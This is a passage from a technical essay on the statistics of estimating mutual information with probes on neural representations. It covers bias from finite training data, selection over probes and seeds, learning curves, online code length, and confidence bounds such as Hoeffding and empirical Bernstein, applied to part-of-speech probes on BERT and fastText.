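The Marathi figure is meaningless because the formula gives an excess of 2.6 bits, or 2.8 bits for a full set of 16 tags, when the entire measured loss was 0.76 bits. The quadratic approximation holds only when θ̂ is close to θ*, which requires many more examples than parameters, but the Marathi probe would have more than three parameters per word. With so few words, a linear probe can probably separate all the tags in the training set. In that case no maximum-likelihood estimate exists, because doubling all the weights always lowers the training loss, and the weights grow without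 limit. A single confident mistake on a new word can then add any number of bits to the test loss. In practice, researchers prevent this by stopping training early or penalising large weights, but the formula doesn't account for either method.

The Turkish data allow a rough check on the size of the excess. fastText gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Pimentel and colleagues point out that a BERT vector determines its word, provided that no two contexts produce exactly the same vector. BERT's vectors must then contain at least as much information about the tag as fastText's. Yet the BERT probe had a loss of 0.36 bits, compared with 0.23 for the fastText probe. Apart from sampling error, at least 0.13 bits of the BERT probe's loss must therefore come from the probe. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to the finite training set.

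When no parameter setting gives the true probabilities, some error remains however large the training set is. Chan splits the error exactly into variance and bias for the reversed divergence, D(q‖p). The variance is the mutual information between the training set and a label drawn from the probe's prediction, given the input. It is zero if every training set would lead to the same prediction. The bias is the divergence of the average prediction from the truth. Cross-entropy uses D(p‖q), so this split does not carry over term by term, but more data still reduce only the variance.

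The formula also assumes independent examples. Words from the same sentence share a topic, an author and an annotator, so 203,762 words may determine the parameters less precisely than 203,762 independent examples would.

### Test loss and the entropy of the label

Once the probe is fixed, its average loss on the test set is an unbiased estimate of its true cross-entropy, because each test example's expected loss equals that cross-entropy. This holds for test sets of any size, including the 412 words in Marathi and the 173,906 in Czech, although the random error is much larger in Marathi. On average, the test loss still overestimates H(T|R) by the gap between H(T|R) and the probe's cross-entropy.

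The usual way to estimate the label entropy H(T), which Pimentel and colleagues also followed, is to insert the observed label frequencies into the entropy formula. This plug-in estimate is too low on average because the observed frequencies are fitted to the sample. They minimize the average −log₂ probability of the sampled labels, so they usually give a lower average than the true frequencies would.

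The plug-in estimate is therefore the training loss of a probe that ignores the representation. Such a probe has K − 1 free parameters, since the K frequencies must sum to 1, and the earlier formula gives the bias:

$$H(T) - \mathbb{E}\big[\hat H(T)\big] \approx \frac{K-1}{2N} \text{ nats}$$

Here N is the number of labels counted. For 16 tags and 203,762 words, the bias is 0.00005 bits. Even for the 15 tags and 412 test words in Marathi, it is only 0.025 bits.

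If the label is the next word from a vocabulary of 50,000, the same 203,762 words give an estimate that is about 0.18 bits too low. The approximation becomes inaccurate as the number of possible labels approaches the number of examples, because many labels never occur in the sample. A later section covers further problems with labels that have very large entropy.

Underestimating H(T) lowers the information estimate, so the result remains conservative. The Miller-Madow correction adds (K − 1)/(2N) and brings the average closer to the truth, but the corrected estimate is no longer reliably low. One can instead count the frequencies on the training set and compute their loss on the test set. That loss is a cross-entropy, so it exceeds H(T), by about (K − 1)/(2n) nats. For part of speech, the choice of estimator makes almost no difference.

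### Choosing the best result

Each probe's test loss is unbiased, but the lowest of several test losses is not. For M probes with measured losses L̂₁, …, L̂_M,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_j \hat L_j\big] \;\le\; \min_j \mathbb{E}\big[\hat L_j\big]$$

The probe with the lowest measured loss is often one that happened to suit the test examples.

Suppose the label is balanced and binary, and the representation is independent of it. Each of 50 probes predicts the label by its own arbitrary rule and always gives its prediction a probability of 60%. Every probe has a true cross-entropy of 1.029 bits, so every probe bound is −0.029 bits. On 100 test examples, the probes' accuracies scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the rules are unrelated, the best of the 50 is right on about 61% of the test examples, and a researcher who reports that probe would estimate the mutual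 information at +0.036 bits when it is actually zero.

This effect grows with the random error of the test loss and the number of candidates. If the probes are equally good and the errors in their test losses are independent and roughly Gaussian, the lowest test loss is on average 0.56 standard deviations too low with 2 probes, 1.54 with 10, and 2.25 with 50. Real probes are evaluated on the same test examples and tend to make the same mistakes, so the errors in their test losses are correlated and the effect is smaller.

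Choosing the best test result from several random seeds is a form of selection, even without a formal search. Voita and Titov trained the same probe on two layers of ELMo with different seeds, which set the initial weights. With one seed, accuracy was 97.48% on the first layer and 97.31% on the second. With another, it was 97.38% and 97.48%. Someone who tried several seeds and reported the best test result for a favoured layer could get either ranking.

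Researchers can avoid selection bias in the test estimate by choosing the probe on the validation set, so that it is fixed before the test. In the example with 50 probes, the winner on a validation set would have an average estimate of −0.029 bits on new test data. This procedure no longer protects the estimate if researchers adjust the probe after seeing the test result, because they have then used the test set as a second validation set.

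When labels are scarce, splitting the data into separate training, validation and test sets leaves few examples in each. Zhu and colleagues describe a rotation that suits small data sets. It divides the data into six parts and trains six probes, each with one part for validation, the next for testing and the other four for training. Every example is used for testing once, and no probe is chosen using its own test examples. The average of the six results estimates the average bound of six probes, each trained on two thirds of the data.

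### The larger of two bounds, and negative values set to zero

In *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) studied networks with a fixed random recurrent part and a small trained linear layer. They gave the fixed part 100 settings, such as how strongly it responds to its input, and estimated how much information the trained representation retains about the setting. The settings were equally frequent by design, so the setting's entropy is exactly log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits and the plug-in bias does not arise. They also fitted and scored their models on different input sequences.

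For each quantity, they computed a held-out lower bound from each of two Gaussian models, one of them applied after a rank transformation of the data. They reported the larger bound, reasoning that both are valid. The larger of two true bounds is also valid, but these are estimates with random error, and taking the larger one means choosing between two probes on the test data. If the two true bounds are equal, the reported figure is too high on average, by up to 0.56 standard deviations when the errors are independent. Choosing between the models on a further set of sequences would avoid this.

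Rajpal and Goodman also set negative estimates of the information in the representation to zero. Mutual information is never negative, so this can only bring a single estimate closer to the truth, but it biases averages upward because it reduces only downward errors. If the true bound is zero and the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.05 bits, the clipped estimate averages 0.02 bits. When results are averaged over many layers or labels, there would then appear to be a little information everywhere. Averaging before clipping largely avoids the problem, as does reporting the negative values.

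In this study, clipping works against the main finding. The central measure, Λ, is 1 minus the ratio of the information about the setting in the trained representation to that in the activity of the network's units. Clipping can only raise the numerator, which lowers Λ, whereas the paper reports that training raises Λ from about 0.78 to 0.96. Taking the larger bound affects both numerator and denominator, so it could raise or lower Λ. The paper reports Λ only when the denominator exceeds 0.2 bits, which would favour overestimated denominators if the true values were close to that threshold.

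Rajpal and Goodman repeated their estimates with shuffled labels, which removes any real relationship between representation and setting. The estimates with the true labels stayed above the shuffled ones throughout training. This check is useful for any probe because maximisation and clipping inflate the shuffled estimates too. It requires putting the shuffled labels through the whole procedure, including the search for the best probe.

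### Copies shared by training and test data

Copies of training examples in the test set hide some of the probe's memorisation. Suppose again that the vectors are random and the labels are coin tosses, but 10% of the test examples also appear in the training set. A probe that memorises its training examples and otherwise gives each label a probability of 1/2 has almost no loss on the copies and a loss of 1 bit on the rest. Its average test loss is about 0.9 bits, so the estimate is about 0.1 bits, although the true mutual information is zero.

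Copied examples that appear in both the training and test sets are a problem because they keep their old labels, including any annotation errors. Short sentences such as "Thank you" will also appear in both sets when text is sampled independently, but each occurrence is labeled independently, so if the label is uncertain, two occurrences may have different labels. Removing copied documents before dividing the data prevents the problem, whereas removing every repeated sentence would change the population that the estimate describes.

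How the data is split matters for the same reason. Splitting a treebank by word would put neighbouring words from the same sentence in both the training and test sets, and their BERT vectors reflect much of the same context. A flexible probe could recognise the sentence and exploit whatever its words have in common. Splitting by sentence avoids this, and splitting by document also separates sentences that share names and phrases. Sampling with replacement before the split can put exact copies of an example in both sets, so it should be done within the training set.

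### Bayesian mutual information

Since a probe's error depends on how much training data it had, an estimate from a single n gives an incomplete picture. Pimentel and Cotterell make this dependence part of the definition. They consider an idealised learner that starts with a prior over the parameters of a family of probes, updates it by Bayes' rule after seeing a data set d_n of n examples, and predicts by averaging over the updated distribution. The Bayesian mutual information is

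$$I_\theta(R \to T \mid d_n) = H_\theta(T \mid d_n) - H_\theta(T \mid R, d_n)$$

Both terms are cross-entropies on data from the true distribution. The first is the learner's loss when it predicts the label without the representation, and the second is its loss with the representation. The difference measures how much the representation helps a learner trained on this particular data.

The losses must be computed under the true distribution. Suppose two coin tosses are independent, so their mutual information is zero. Before seeing any data, a learner assigns probability 2/3 to the second toss matching the first. Under the learner's own probabilities, knowing the first toss reduces uncertainty about the second from 1 bit to 0.918, an apparent gain of 0.082 bits. On real tosses, knowing the first raises the learner's average loss on the second from 1 bit to 1.085, so the Bayesian mutual information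 is −0.085 bits. Measuring a probe's confidence instead of its loss therefore risks overestimating the mutual information.

The definition replaces H(T) with a cross-entropy, which is at least as large, so the result may not be a lower bound on I(T;R). Pimentel and Cotterell prove that it is a lower bound if the learner's estimate of the label frequencies is at least as close to the true frequencies, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, as the average of its predictions over all representations. They expect simple smoothed counts to satisfy this condition when the label has few values.

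As the amount of data n grows, the Bayesian mutual information provably converges to I(T;R) if the family contains the true distribution, the prior does not exclude it and some regularity conditions hold. If the family does not contain the true distribution, the limit is the V-information, which is the reduction in loss that the best members of the family achieve by using the representation. For a linear probe, the limit is therefore the reduction achieved by the best linear predictors, which may be well below the mutual information.

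The data-processing inequality does not hold for this quantity. In an example from Pimentel and Cotterell, the learner does not know the average of a count, and the probability of a label depends on how far the count is above or below that average. Subtracting the average from the count leaves the mutual information unchanged, but the learner no longer has to estimate the average.

### Learning curves

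Pimentel and Cotterell measured the Bayesian mutual information for part of speech and for dependency labels, which describe the grammatical relation between two words. For each task, they ran 50 experiments in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, with training sets ranging from one example to the whole treebank. Computing the full Bayesian average was impractical, so they used the single most probable parameter setting, which amounts to training an ordinary probe with a penalty on large weights.

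On English dependency labels, BERT and two related models had negative estimates when data were scarce, meaning that predictions from their vectors were worse than predictions from label frequencies alone. fastText's estimates were positive even then. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute the difference to overfitting in high-dimensional representations. The part-of-speech curves for English, Basque and Turkish had nearly levelled off at the full treebank. The dependency curves were still rising, so those estimates would probably have increased with more data.

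They also gave each word a fixed random vector. In English, the mutual information estimate for these vectors rose slowly and ended near the estimate for fastText. Both kinds of vector identify the word, so their mutual information with the tag should be the same, but a probe has to learn the tag of each random vector separately.

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, show that the ranking of representations can depend on where along such a curve they are compared. In their constructed example, the label is the parity (odd or even) of a hidden subset of random bits. One representation is a noisy copy of the label, and the other is the bits themselves. With 10% noise, the copy carries 0.531 bits about the label, like the feature in the earlier examples, and a probe can use it after a few examples. The bits determine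 the label completely, so they carry 1 bit. But with 100 bits and 50 examples, a probe can still only guess the label of almost every new input. At 120 examples, a learner that solves the resulting linear equations finds the hidden subset with probability above 99.999%. Measurements at 50 and 120 examples would therefore rank the two representations in opposite orders.

The same reversal occurred with real data. Whitney and colleagues trained probes to recognise handwritten digits from three representations: one from a network trained on photographs of objects, the raw pixels, and one from an autoencoder, which compresses images into a few numbers. The table gives the validation losses, converted to bits.

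| Training examples | Photograph network | Pixels | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.27 | 2.22 | 1.01 |
| 31,936 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The autoencoder ranks best with 60 examples and worst with 31,936. Neither ranking matches the mutual information, because both networks compute their representations from the pixels, and by the data-processing inequality the pixels must contain at least as much information about the digit as either representation. Even with nearly 32,000 examples, about half of the pixel probe's loss must be the probe's own error.

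Whitney and colleagues therefore propose fixing a target loss and measuring how many examples a probe needs to reach it. To reach a loss of 0.14 bits, a probe needed 3,395 examples with the photograph network and 31,936 with the pixels. With the autoencoder, it had not reached that loss by then. With only 60 examples, the method returns "more than 60" for all three, so it does not rank them prematurely. The method measures how quickly a probe learns, which is different from mutual information.

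### Online code length

Voita and Titov combine the whole learning curve into one number. The sender and receiver in their message-sending setup now start without a shared trained probe. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels with a uniform code, at log₂ K bits each. Both sides train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses it to encode the labels up to 0.2% of the data. They retrain on everything sent so far, encode the next block, and continue through 0.4%, 0.8% and so on up to 100%. The total is

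$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 q_i\big(\text{labels } t_i + 1 \text{ to } t_{i+1} \mid \text{their representations}\big)$$

where t_i is the number of labels sent by the end of block i, S is the number of blocks, and q_i is the probe trained on the first t_i labels.

Each probe encodes only labels that were not in its training data, so the code length has no training-set bias. If the examples are independent, the expected code length is at least n times H(T|R). H(T) minus the code length per label is therefore another lower bound on the mutual information, in expectation. This bound is usually looser than the one from the final probe because it includes the losses of earlier, less accurate probes. The code length minus the final probe's loss on the same labels serves as a measure of the probe model's description length.

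For ELMo's first layer and about 950,000 words, Voita and Titov measured a code length of 0.10 bits per word for real tags and 0.56 for random tags like those in Hewitt and Liang's memorisation test. On the layer below, which does not depend on context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the code for the random tags was longer, at 0.33 bits against 0.19. The probe could learn the random tags, but it needed more examples. Code length ranked the layers consistently across the five random seeds they tried, but accuracy did not.

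These figures also show that a parameter count is a poor guide to an MLP's error. The probe had about 2.07 million weights, so d/(2n) would give an excess of 1.6 bits per word even with all the data. The code for the real tags used a sixteenth as many bits per word, including those from the early stages. Many settings of an MLP's weights give the same predictions, and training that starts from small weights and stops early uses only part of the network's flexibility.

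Whitney and colleagues object that the code length grows without limit as n increases whenever the label remains uncertain. They propose subtracting the conditional entropy from the loss at each training size and summing the differences, and say that this sum is bounded. Pimentel and Cotterell argue that the sum also becomes infinite when a probe's parameters are continuous. The d/(2n) formula supports their argument, because the sum of d/(2i) over training sizes i up to n grows without limit, like (d/2) ln n. The version that Whitney and colleagues recommend in practice counts only loss above a chosen threshold, so it stays finite if the probe's loss eventually falls below the threshold and remains there.

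### How much training data is enough

Zhu and colleagues offer a method for choosing the size of a probing data set. A researcher first compares two probes or two representations in a small pilot study, then puts half the difference in accuracy into a generalisation bound (a guarantee on how far a trained classifier can be from the best one of its kind) and solves for the data set size, n.

The calculation behind the recommended sizes contains a counting error, so the sizes are not guarantees. The bound depends on the number of possible classifiers. A linear probe with 769 parameters of 32 bits each has 2^(32×769) possible settings, but Zhu and colleagues count 2³² × 769. With the correct number, the required sizes for such a probe would be about 350 times larger. In their example with 4,096 dimensions and 65,536 training examples, the stated margin of 0.039 in accuracy becomes 1.67, which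 guarantees nothing because accuracy cannot exceed 1.

Even as a rule of thumb, the method is unstable, because the recommended size varies with the inverse square of the pilot difference. For comparing BERT with GloVe (word vectors averaged over the sentence) on detecting a sentence's tense, the recommendation ranged from 158,315 to 4,600,037 training examples, depending on the pilot sample. In the experiments, 16,384 training and 4,096 test examples were enough to detect the difference reliably.

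A learning curve gives a more direct estimate of the excess loss from finite training data. If this excess is proportional to 1/n, as in the d/(2n) formula, halving the training set doubles it, so the rise in test loss is about equal to the excess with the full set. For the English linear probe, training on half the data (101,881 words) should raise the loss by about 0.041 bits. A large rise means that the training set still limits the estimate. Subtracting the predicted excess from the measured loss extrapolates the curve to unlimited data, but the resulting estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve and can exceed the mutual information. Only the uncorrected estimate is guaranteed to be a lower bound, and only in expectation.

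## Variance and confidence bounds on a held-out set

A fixed probe's test loss equals its true cross-entropy on average, but it can be too low on any one test set. The estimated lower bound is then too high and may exceed the mutual information. The likely size of this error depends on how much the loss varies between examples.

### The standard error

The test cross-entropy is the mean of N losses, one for each test example:

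$$\hat L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i, \qquad \ell_i = -\log_2 q(t_i \mid r_i)$$

If the examples are independent, the variance of this mean is the variance of a single loss divided by N. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error, is therefore

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where s is the standard deviation of the N losses. The formula applies to a probe chosen without looking at the test set, since selection also biases the mean. With the 24,958 test words of the English treebank and a standard deviation of 1 bit, the standard error is 0.006 bits. Halving it would take four times as many words.

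A few confident mistakes can account for most of s, because the variance depends on squared deviations. Suppose a probe's loss is 20 bits on one word in 1,000 and 0.1 bits on the rest. The rare large losses raise the mean by only 0.02 bits, but they produce all of the standard deviation of 0.63 bits. For the binary feature that probes predict correctly 90% of the time, the loss has a standard deviation of 0.95 bits with a calibrated probe and 3.99 bits with the probe that has 99.99% confidence. The overconfident probe needs almost 18 times as many test examples to reach the same standard error, although both probes are equally accurate.

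Rarer mistakes may not appear in the test set at all. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, point out that an event with probability 1/N is missing from N samples at least a quarter of the time, and about 37% of the time when N is large. If the probe's loss on such an example has no upper limit, neither does the error in the test loss, and the measured standard deviation does not reflect the missing example.

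### A guarantee for capped losses

A limit on the loss makes a guarantee possible. By Theorem 5.1 of McAllester and Stratos, if every loss lies between 0 and F, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$\big|\hat L - H_q(T \mid R)\big| \;\le\; F\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

This is a form of Hoeffding's inequality, and it holds for any distribution of independent examples because cross-entropy is an average of bounded numbers. In contrast, estimators that average exponentials are unstable because very rare samples can dominate the average.

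A softmax probe has no built-in limit F, but a researcher can impose one by mixing its predictions with a uniform distribution over the K labels:

$$q_\alpha(t \mid r) = (1-\alpha)\,q(t \mid r) + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Every label now has a probability of at least α/K, so no loss exceeds log₂(K/α). The mixed probabilities still sum to 1, so the cross-entropy of q_α still gives a lower bound on the mutual information. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) applies the same mixing to next-token predictions and calls it prediction smoothing.

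Mixing raises the loss on any word by at most log₂(1/(1 − α)), because q_α is at least (1 − α)q. For 1% mixing, this bound is 0.0145 bits. The loss falls wherever the original probe gave the correct label a probability below 1/K. With 16 labels and 1% mixing, the loss on a word whose correct label had a probability of one in a million falls from 19.9 bits to 10.6. About 40 such words among the 24,958 would offset the increase in loss on all the others.

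For the English test set, with K = 16, α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the cap is log₂ 1,600 = 10.64 bits. The guaranteed margin is

$$10.64 \times \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 24{,}958}} \approx 10.64 \times 0.0086 \approx 0.09 \text{ bits}$$

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives the exact range of a smoothed loss, which is slightly narrower because even a fully confident correct prediction has a nonzero loss after smoothing. Here the range is 10.63 bits, so the margin hardly changes.

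More mixing lowers the cap but costs more on ordinary predictions:

| Mixing α | Cap (bits) | Margin at 95% (bits) | Largest cost of mixing (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13.97 | 0.120 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 10.64 | 0.091 | 0.014 |
| 10% | 7.32 | 0.063 | 0.152 |

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues solve this trade-off in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025). If C is the factor that multiplies the cap, the best α is about C/(1 + C). In the English example, C is 0.0086, so the best α is about 0.85%, and 1% is nearly optimal. The researcher has to fix α before the test, using either this formula or the validation set.

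The guarantee can also hold for several probes simultaneously, so a researcher may pick the best one on the test set itself. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, state the standard extension, which divides δ by the number of candidates. For 50 probes with the same cap, this increases the English margin from 0.09 to 0.13 bits.

### Using the observed variance

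Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable losses possible, half of them 0 and half at the cap, which would have a standard deviation of 5.3 bits in the English example. A good probe's losses vary much less, and most error bars in practice use their measured standard deviation instead. By the central limit theorem, the mean of many independent losses is approximately normal, so the true cross-entropy lies within 1.96 standard errors of the test loss about 95% of the time.

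Pimentel and colleagues report their cross-entropies without error bars or standard deviations, but the mean loss limits how large the standard deviation s can be. If losses lie between 0 and F, then ℓ² ≤ Fℓ, so a mean of μ implies a variance of at most μ(F − μ). Mixing raises the measured cross-entropy from 0.23 bits to at most 0.245, so s is at most 1.6 bits. The normal approximation then gives a margin of at most ±0.02 bits, less than a quarter of the guaranteed margin.

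The normal approximation is less reliable on small test sets, where a few large losses may be over- or under-represented. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, find that it works for language-model benchmarks with thousands of examples but usually makes error bars far too small below a few hundred. The Marathi test set, with 412 words, is close to that range.

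The empirical Bernstein bound combines a guarantee with the observed variance. For losses between 0 and F, Maurer and Pontil prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

$$H_q(T \mid R) \;\le\; \hat L + s\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{7F\ln(2/\delta)}{3(N-1)}$$

The proof starts from Bennett's inequality, a similar bound that requires the true variance. Maurer and Pontil then show that the true standard deviation is unlikely to be much larger than the observed one. For the English test set, it is larger by at most 0.18 bits, with 97.5% confidence. Each step may fail with probability δ/2, so the bound contains ln(2/δ).

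The cap F now appears only in the last term, which shrinks like 1/N. According to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), estimating the variance widens the bound relatively little overall. In the English example, knowing the true variance would reduce the margin only from 0.031 to 0.025 bits.

The following table gives the amount to add to the measured loss to get a 95% upper limit on the true cross-entropy. It assumes independent words, 1% mixing and the largest standard deviation possible at each mean loss (1.6 bits for English and 2.75 bits for Marathi).

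| Method | English, 24,958 words | Marathi, 412 words |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.017 | 0.22 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.031 | 0.59 |
| Hoeffding | 0.082 | 0.64 |

Using the observed variance narrows the guaranteed margin a lot with 24,958 words but very little with 412, where the last term alone contributes 0.22 bits. Both guaranteed margins for Marathi are nearly as large as the measured cross-entropy of 0.76 bits.

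### A lower bound on the mutual information at 95% confidence

A lower limit on I(T;R) needs an upper limit on the cross-entropy and a lower limit on H(T). An overestimate of the cross-entropy only weakens the bound, so both limits can be one-sided. If each fails with a probability of at most 2.5%, then with at least 95% confidence

$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; \hat H(T) - \varepsilon_H - \hat L_\alpha - \varepsilon_L$$

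where L̂_α is the mixed probe's test loss, and ε_H and ε_L are the margins for the entropy and the loss.

The plug-in estimate of H(T) is too low on average, which is safe here, but by chance it can still come out too high. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to functions that no single observation can change much, limits this. Changing one tag among n changes the plug-in entropy by at most (log₂ n + 1.44)/n bits. With the 203,762 English training words, this gives an ε_H of 0.057 bits. At 97.5% confidence, the empirical Bernstein margin ε_L is 0.034 bits. The result is

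$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; 3.61 - 0.057 - 0.245 - 0.034 \approx 3.27 \text{ bits}$$

With Hoeffding's margin, the lower limit would be 3.22 bits. Either margin gives a guaranteed limit only a little below the estimate of 3.38 bits, as long as the words are independent.

Researchers who accept the normal approximation can treat the whole estimate as one average. They take label frequencies p̂(t) from the training set and compute log₂(q(t | r)/p̂(t)) for each of the N test words. The mean of these values is the information estimate, and their standard deviation divided by √N is its standard error. This standard error also accounts for the partial cancellation between errors in the entropy and cross-entropy estimates, which occurs because rare tags tend to have both high surprise and high loss. Using training-set frequencies makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but the excess is negligible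 for the English tags.

### Words from the same document

The words in a treebank are not independent, and this affects the test loss as well as the fitted parameters. If the probe handles an unusual text badly, its loss is higher on many of that text's words at once. The test set then contains less evidence than N independent words would, so s/√N underestimates the standard error of the mean loss.

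Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect. For clusters of m examples whose losses have an average correlation of ρ within a cluster, the variance of the mean is larger by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

A correlation that would be negligible in a short sentence can matter in a long document. With 500 words per document and a correlation of only 0.01, the variance is about 6 times what it would be if the words were independent. The standard error is therefore 2.4 times as large, and 24,958 words give about as much precision as 4,200 independent ones.

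The clustered standard error estimates this effect from the test losses. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for language-model benchmarks with related questions. In terms of probe losses, it is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(\ell_i - \hat L)\Big)^2}$$

The inner sum adds the deviations within document c before squaring. If the losses in a document are unrelated, their deviations mostly cancel and the result is close to s/√N. If the losses are all high or all low together, the deviations accumulate. On DROP, a benchmark with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, where the ordinary formula gave 0.44. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, the clustered error was 0.51 points and the ordinary one 0.46, so the size of the correction is hard to guess in advance.

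Resampling whole documents, known as a cluster bootstrap, serves the same purpose. The researcher draws D documents at random with replacement from a test set of D documents, recomputes the average loss over all their words, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times without retraining the probe. The standard deviation of these averages estimates the standard error. Miller also advises drawing whole clusters when subsampling a test set that is too large to use in full.

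Both methods need many clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested them on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates several variants of each school maths problem from a template. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, but the ordinary 95% intervals stayed about as wide and contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised coverage to 85%. On a software benchmark, resampling failed completely when all the tasks came from a single source, because every resample was that same source.

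Qiu got better results by estimating ρ from other questions and widening the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect. On the concentrated GSM-Symbolic sets, the widened intervals contained the true score 93–98% of the time. A researcher with few test documents could try the same method, estimating ρ from the validation set if that set has more documents than the test set.

Guaranteed margins are much wider when documents, rather than words, are treated as the independent units. Suppose the English test words came from 250 documents of equal length. Hoeffding's two-sided margin would rise from 0.09 to 0.91 bits. If the average loss per document had a standard deviation of 0.15 bits, the one-sided empirical Bernstein margin would be 0.39 bits, almost all of it from the bound's last term, while the normal approximation would give 0.016 bits. The guaranteed margins are so much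 wider because they must allow for rare documents with very high losses, unlike any of the 250.

Some guarantees for dependent tokens don't use the number of documents as the sample size, but they cover less. The bound in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) covers only new next tokens in contexts already in the data. Finzi and colleagues tighten it by using the variance of the loss, but their bound has the same restriction. An equivalent bound for a probe would cover new labels for the same sentences, whereas I(T;R) also covers new sentences.

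### Variation across training seeds

Variation in loss between training seeds is separate from the error due to sampling the test examples. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, warns that repeated runs on one test set cannot reveal the sampling error. Suppose two deterministic models answer 50 and 52 of the same 100 questions correctly, and which questions one gets right is unrelated to which the other does. Every rerun gives the same scores, but across new sets of 100 questions each score would have a standard deviation of about 5.

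The right error bar depends on the claim. The probe bound is valid for any fixed probe, so a lower limit on I(T;R) from a single probe only has to account for sampling error in the held-out set. A claim about a training method, such as that MLP probes reach a lower loss than linear ones, also has to account for variation between training runs, which requires several seeds.

A larger test set does not reduce seed variation. If the losses of different seeds have a standard deviation of 0.010 bits and the sampling error is 0.006 bits, their combined standard deviation is 0.0117 bits. Four times as many test words would lower it only to 0.0104 bits. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found a similar problem in evaluations that use a language model as the judge. Standard errors that ignored choices such as the judge model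 and the prompt wording were 53–70% too small. The naive 95% intervals also became less reliable as the data grew, because they narrowed around the result of one set-up.

Researchers who have trained probes with several random seeds can average the probes' predicted probabilities and treat the result as a new probe. Because −log₂ is convex, the new probe's loss on each example is never higher than the average of the individual losses, so its bound is at least as tight as the average of the individual bounds.

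### Paired differences

When two probes are scored on the same test examples, their errors are related, since both tend to lose more on the same difficult words. The researcher should therefore compute the difference between the two losses on each example and find the standard error of those differences. If the losses have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of r, this is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\,r\,s_1 s_2}{N}}$$

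Treating the two probes' test losses as independent sets their correlation r to zero. If the losses have equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.9, pairing them reduces the standard error of their mean difference by a factor of 3.2, equivalent to having ten times as many test examples. The label's entropy is the same for both probes, so it cancels when their bounds are subtracted, and its uncertainty does not affect the comparison. For words grouped in documents, Miller applies the clustered standard error formula to the paired differences.

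The Marathi results show how much the uncertainty in a comparison can depend on the correlation between the two probes' losses. On the same 412 test words, the BERT probe had an average loss of 0.76 bits and the fastText probe 0.90. If both standard deviations were 1.5 bits, the unpaired standard error of the difference would be 0.10 bits, and the observed difference of 0.14 could easily be chance. With a correlation of 0.8, the paired standard error would be 0.047 bits, and the same difference would be three standard errors from zero. Readers can't tell which case applies from the average losses alone, so researchers publishing such comparisons should report the paired standard error or release the loss for each word.

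## Why the probe with the lowest cross-entropy is preferred, and the objections

Every probe gives a lower bound on I(T;R), so training several probes on the same representation gives several lower bounds on the same number. The highest bound is the closest to the true value, and it comes from the probe with the lowest cross-entropy. This is why Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe, whatever its size. The usual advice had been to keep probes simple so that they could not learn the task themselves.

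### The highest lower bound

For any set Q of probes,

$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; \max_{q \in Q}\big[H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)\big] \;=\; H(T) - \min_{q \in Q} H_q(T \mid R)$$

Adding probes to Q can raise the maximum but never lower it, and the maximum can never exceed I(T;R). Larger networks also include smaller ones as special cases. For example, an MLP with ReLU hidden units can reproduce any linear probe exactly if it has two hidden units per label, or 32 for 16 tags. With unlimited training data, a researcher therefore loses nothing by allowing large probes.

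This argument supports choosing the probe with the lowest cross-entropy, which need not be the biggest, although Pimentel and colleagues put it under the heading "Bigger Probes are Better". With limited data, a large probe may overfit and have a higher cross-entropy than a small one. For each estimate, they searched over 50 MLPs with a random number of layers, hidden size and dropout rate, and with each hidden layer half the size of the one before. They evaluated the MLP with the lowest validation cross-entropy on the test set, so the chosen probe could be a small one.

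*InfoTaxa* (2026), a study of image and DNA representations of organisms, applies the same rule to several types of probe. An MLP gave the highest or joint-highest bound in every setting. A wider MLP came close, while linear and nearest-neighbour probes (the latter predict from the most similar training examples) generally gave looser bounds. For one image model, the MLP and the nearest-neighbour probe nearly agreed on an organism's family, but the MLP's bound was higher for species, where there are many more labels. With shuffled labels, the estimate was zero at every taxonomic rank. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026), which uses probes to estimate how much uncertainty about a set of objects remains once a representation is known, compares linear, quadratic, deep and attention probes for the same reason.

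### Control tasks and selectivity

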